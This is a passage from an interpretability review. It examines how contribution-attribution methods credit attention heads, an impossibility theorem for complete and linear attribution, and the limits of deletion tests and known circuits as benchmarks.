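### High credit on every prompt

UNPACK, Chen and colleagues' backward method, assigns a lot of credit to attention heads in layer 0. In the name-completion task, five layer 0 heads received 55% of the credit that UNPACK traced from the name movers to earlier heads. In the known circuit, S-inhibition heads feed the name movers, but the highest-scoring S-inhibition head received 1.5% of this credit.

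Chen and colleagues therefore ran UNPACK on matched control prompts in which no name repeats. The table compares the heads' shares of the credit. The label 8.6 means head 6 in layer 8.

| Receiving heads | Contributing head | Name completion | Control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 8.6 (S-inhibition) | 1.46% | 0.60% | −59% |
| S-inhibition | 3.0 (duplicate token) | 4.39% | 0.21% | −95% |
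| S-inhibition | 5.5 (induction) | 3.01% | 0.25% | −92% |
| Induction | 4.11 (previous token) | 2.92% | 0.46% | −84% |
| Name movers | 0.8 (not in the circuit) | 13.26% | 13.61% | +3% |
| Name movers | 0.1 (duplicate token) | 13.09% | 16.71% | +28% |
| S-inhibition | 0.10 (duplicate token) | 12.09% | 9.08% | −25% |

Chen and colleagues also counted how often each head appeared among the contributors, using only the control prompts on which the model did not favour the original prompt's correct name. Circuit heads appeared less often in the controls, by 30 to 70 percentage points in layers 2 to 6 and about 15 points in layers 7 and 8. The frequency fell by at most 19 points for the strongest heads outside the circuit and hardly changed for layer 0 heads.

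The layer 0 heads have been compared to a bias term, which adds much the same thing on every prompt. But heads 0.1 and 0.10 also keep their credit in the controls, and they belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by intervention. A stable share of the credit therefore doesn't show that a component is unnecessary for the task.

It also doesn't show that a component is unimportant to the model. In the ablation tests on Pythia models, early components were among the most damaging to remove from the MLPs' inputs. High credit for such components may accurately describe what the model relies on generally, even though it doesn't help identify what is special about name completion.

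The comparison also needs a suitable control prompt. Chen and colleagues had none for the greater-than task, so they could only remove the layer 0 components from the ranking.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that some kinds of attribution cannot reliably answer certain questions about a model. Their result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ for the input features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs:

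$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(X)]$$

Linearity means that the scores for a sum of functions are the sums of the scores for each function. So if a model adds up one function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

The theorem also requires the baseline to include inputs away from $x$, and the class of possible models to be rich enough that a model's behaviour near $x$ doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this last condition. When all the conditions hold, no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing on questions about the model's behaviour near $x$, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output.

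An example with one input shows why. Let $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = \min(3x,\,4-x)$, with a baseline of 0. Both functions equal 2 at $x = 2$ and 0 at the baseline, so every complete method gives the input a score of 2 in both. Yet a small increase in $x$ raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$. The score does equal the drop in each function's output when the input returns to 0.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, are complete and linear. Several of the decomposition methods fail at least one condition:

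- DePass is not linear, because softmax sharing can credit an input for a neuron that depends only on another input.
- The token scores of AttnLRP, UNPACK and ALTI-Logit are not complete.
- LRP with frozen attention and the ratio rule is complete only in a model without biases.

An incomplete score can show the direction of an effect when a complete one does not. For positive inputs, we can write $f_2$ as a network of two neurons, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$. At $x=2$, the ratio rule with a separate bias term assigns $6 - 8 = -2$ to the input and 4 to the bias. The input's negative score correctly indicates that the output falls as the input rises. If we make the input's score complete by adding the bias term to it, the score returns to 2 and its sign no longer matches the direction of the effect.

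A method that fails a condition isn't necessarily accurate, however, since one that produces random scores would also fall outside the theorem. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients will mislead us about a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question precisely. One can then often answer it directly by running the model on altered inputs.

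### What deletion tests measure

Researchers usually check contribution scores by deleting high-scoring tokens or components. One problem is that deletion produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Hong and colleagues test DePass by removing tokens and joining the rest, so "The capital of France is" without "capital" becomes "The of France is". The probability of "Paris" may fall partly because the sentence is now ungrammatical.

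Damaged text can also make some predictions more likely. In a sample of ordinary text, Chen and colleagues found that the model's top prediction was a newline or punctuation mark about two thirds of the time, and that the probability of these tokens rose as the context disappeared. A ranking that correctly identified the important words could then score badly. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only sentences where the model predicted an alphabetic word with at least 10% probability.

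The formula for the score matters too. Hong and colleagues use the absolute value of the relative change in probability, $|p - p'|/p$, which rewards finding influential tokens whether they support the correct answer or oppose it. If deleting a token raises the correct answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the change is 100%, the same as if the probability had fallen to zero.

The measured effect of a component depends on what replaces its output. Suppose a head writes the vector $(4,0)$ on every prompt. Replacing its output with zero removes the whole vector, while replacing it with the head's average output, or with its output on another prompt, changes nothing. An intervention that uses a control prompt would therefore show no effect for this head, even if the model couldn't work without it. This may explain part of the disagreement over layer 0, because contribution scores measure a component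 against zero. CD-T avoids the mismatch by starting from the difference between a head's output and its average output on reference prompts.

Rushing and Nanda compared three replacements for the output of one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The final normalisation divisor fell on 91% of those tokens when the replacement was the head's output on other text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zeros. Zeroing the output of another head, in the last layer, could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

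Self-repair also affects these tests. If a backup compensates for the loss of the most important head, removing that head will cause only a small drop, even when the ranking correctly puts it first. Removing many heads at once, as Hong and colleagues did, makes this less likely but gives less information about any single head.

### Circuits as an answer key

Comparing a method's scores with a manually found circuit requires no deletions during the test, but the circuit was found through interventions, so it depends on the control prompts and replacements the researchers chose. A method that gives low scores to the backup name movers in the name-completion circuit may be right about the run without interventions, but those scores still count as errors in the comparison.

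The circuit may also be incomplete. If a method gives a high score to a head outside it, the method may be wrong or the original search may have missed the head. Automated searches don't resolve this, since ACDC can miss components that belong in a circuit, as Arras and colleagues note. Agreement with a known circuit is still useful evidence that a method's ranking isn't arbitrary.

### When a description of the run is what we need

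In response to the gap between contribution and causal effect, Chen and colleagues argue that contribution complements intervention. A contribution describes the computation that took place, while an intervention shows what would happen in a different one.

In the self-repair example, removing $x$ leaves the output at 5, so an ablation would suggest that $x$ was unimportant. The description is valuable here because it shows that $x$ supplied the entire output in the original run. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the responsible component is the one that acted or the one that would have taken over.

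When we ask which passage of a long prompt a model used for a particular answer, we are asking about the run that took place. Suppose two passages contain the same fact and the model copied it from one of them. Deleting either passage alone might leave the answer unchanged, but a good decomposition could still identify the one the model used. Frozen attention works fairly well for this when the answer depends on copied content, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to one passage and not the other.

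Other uses depend on the total effect. Someone who wants to delete a head to save computation, edit out a fact or suppress an unwanted behaviour needs to know how the rest of the model will respond, which the original run doesn't show. Contributions can still suggest which components to test, reducing the work. Janiak and colleagues recommend following direct logit attribution with activation patching. They also recommend checking the scores on varied prompts with different correct answers, where a constant push towards one word would tend to average out.
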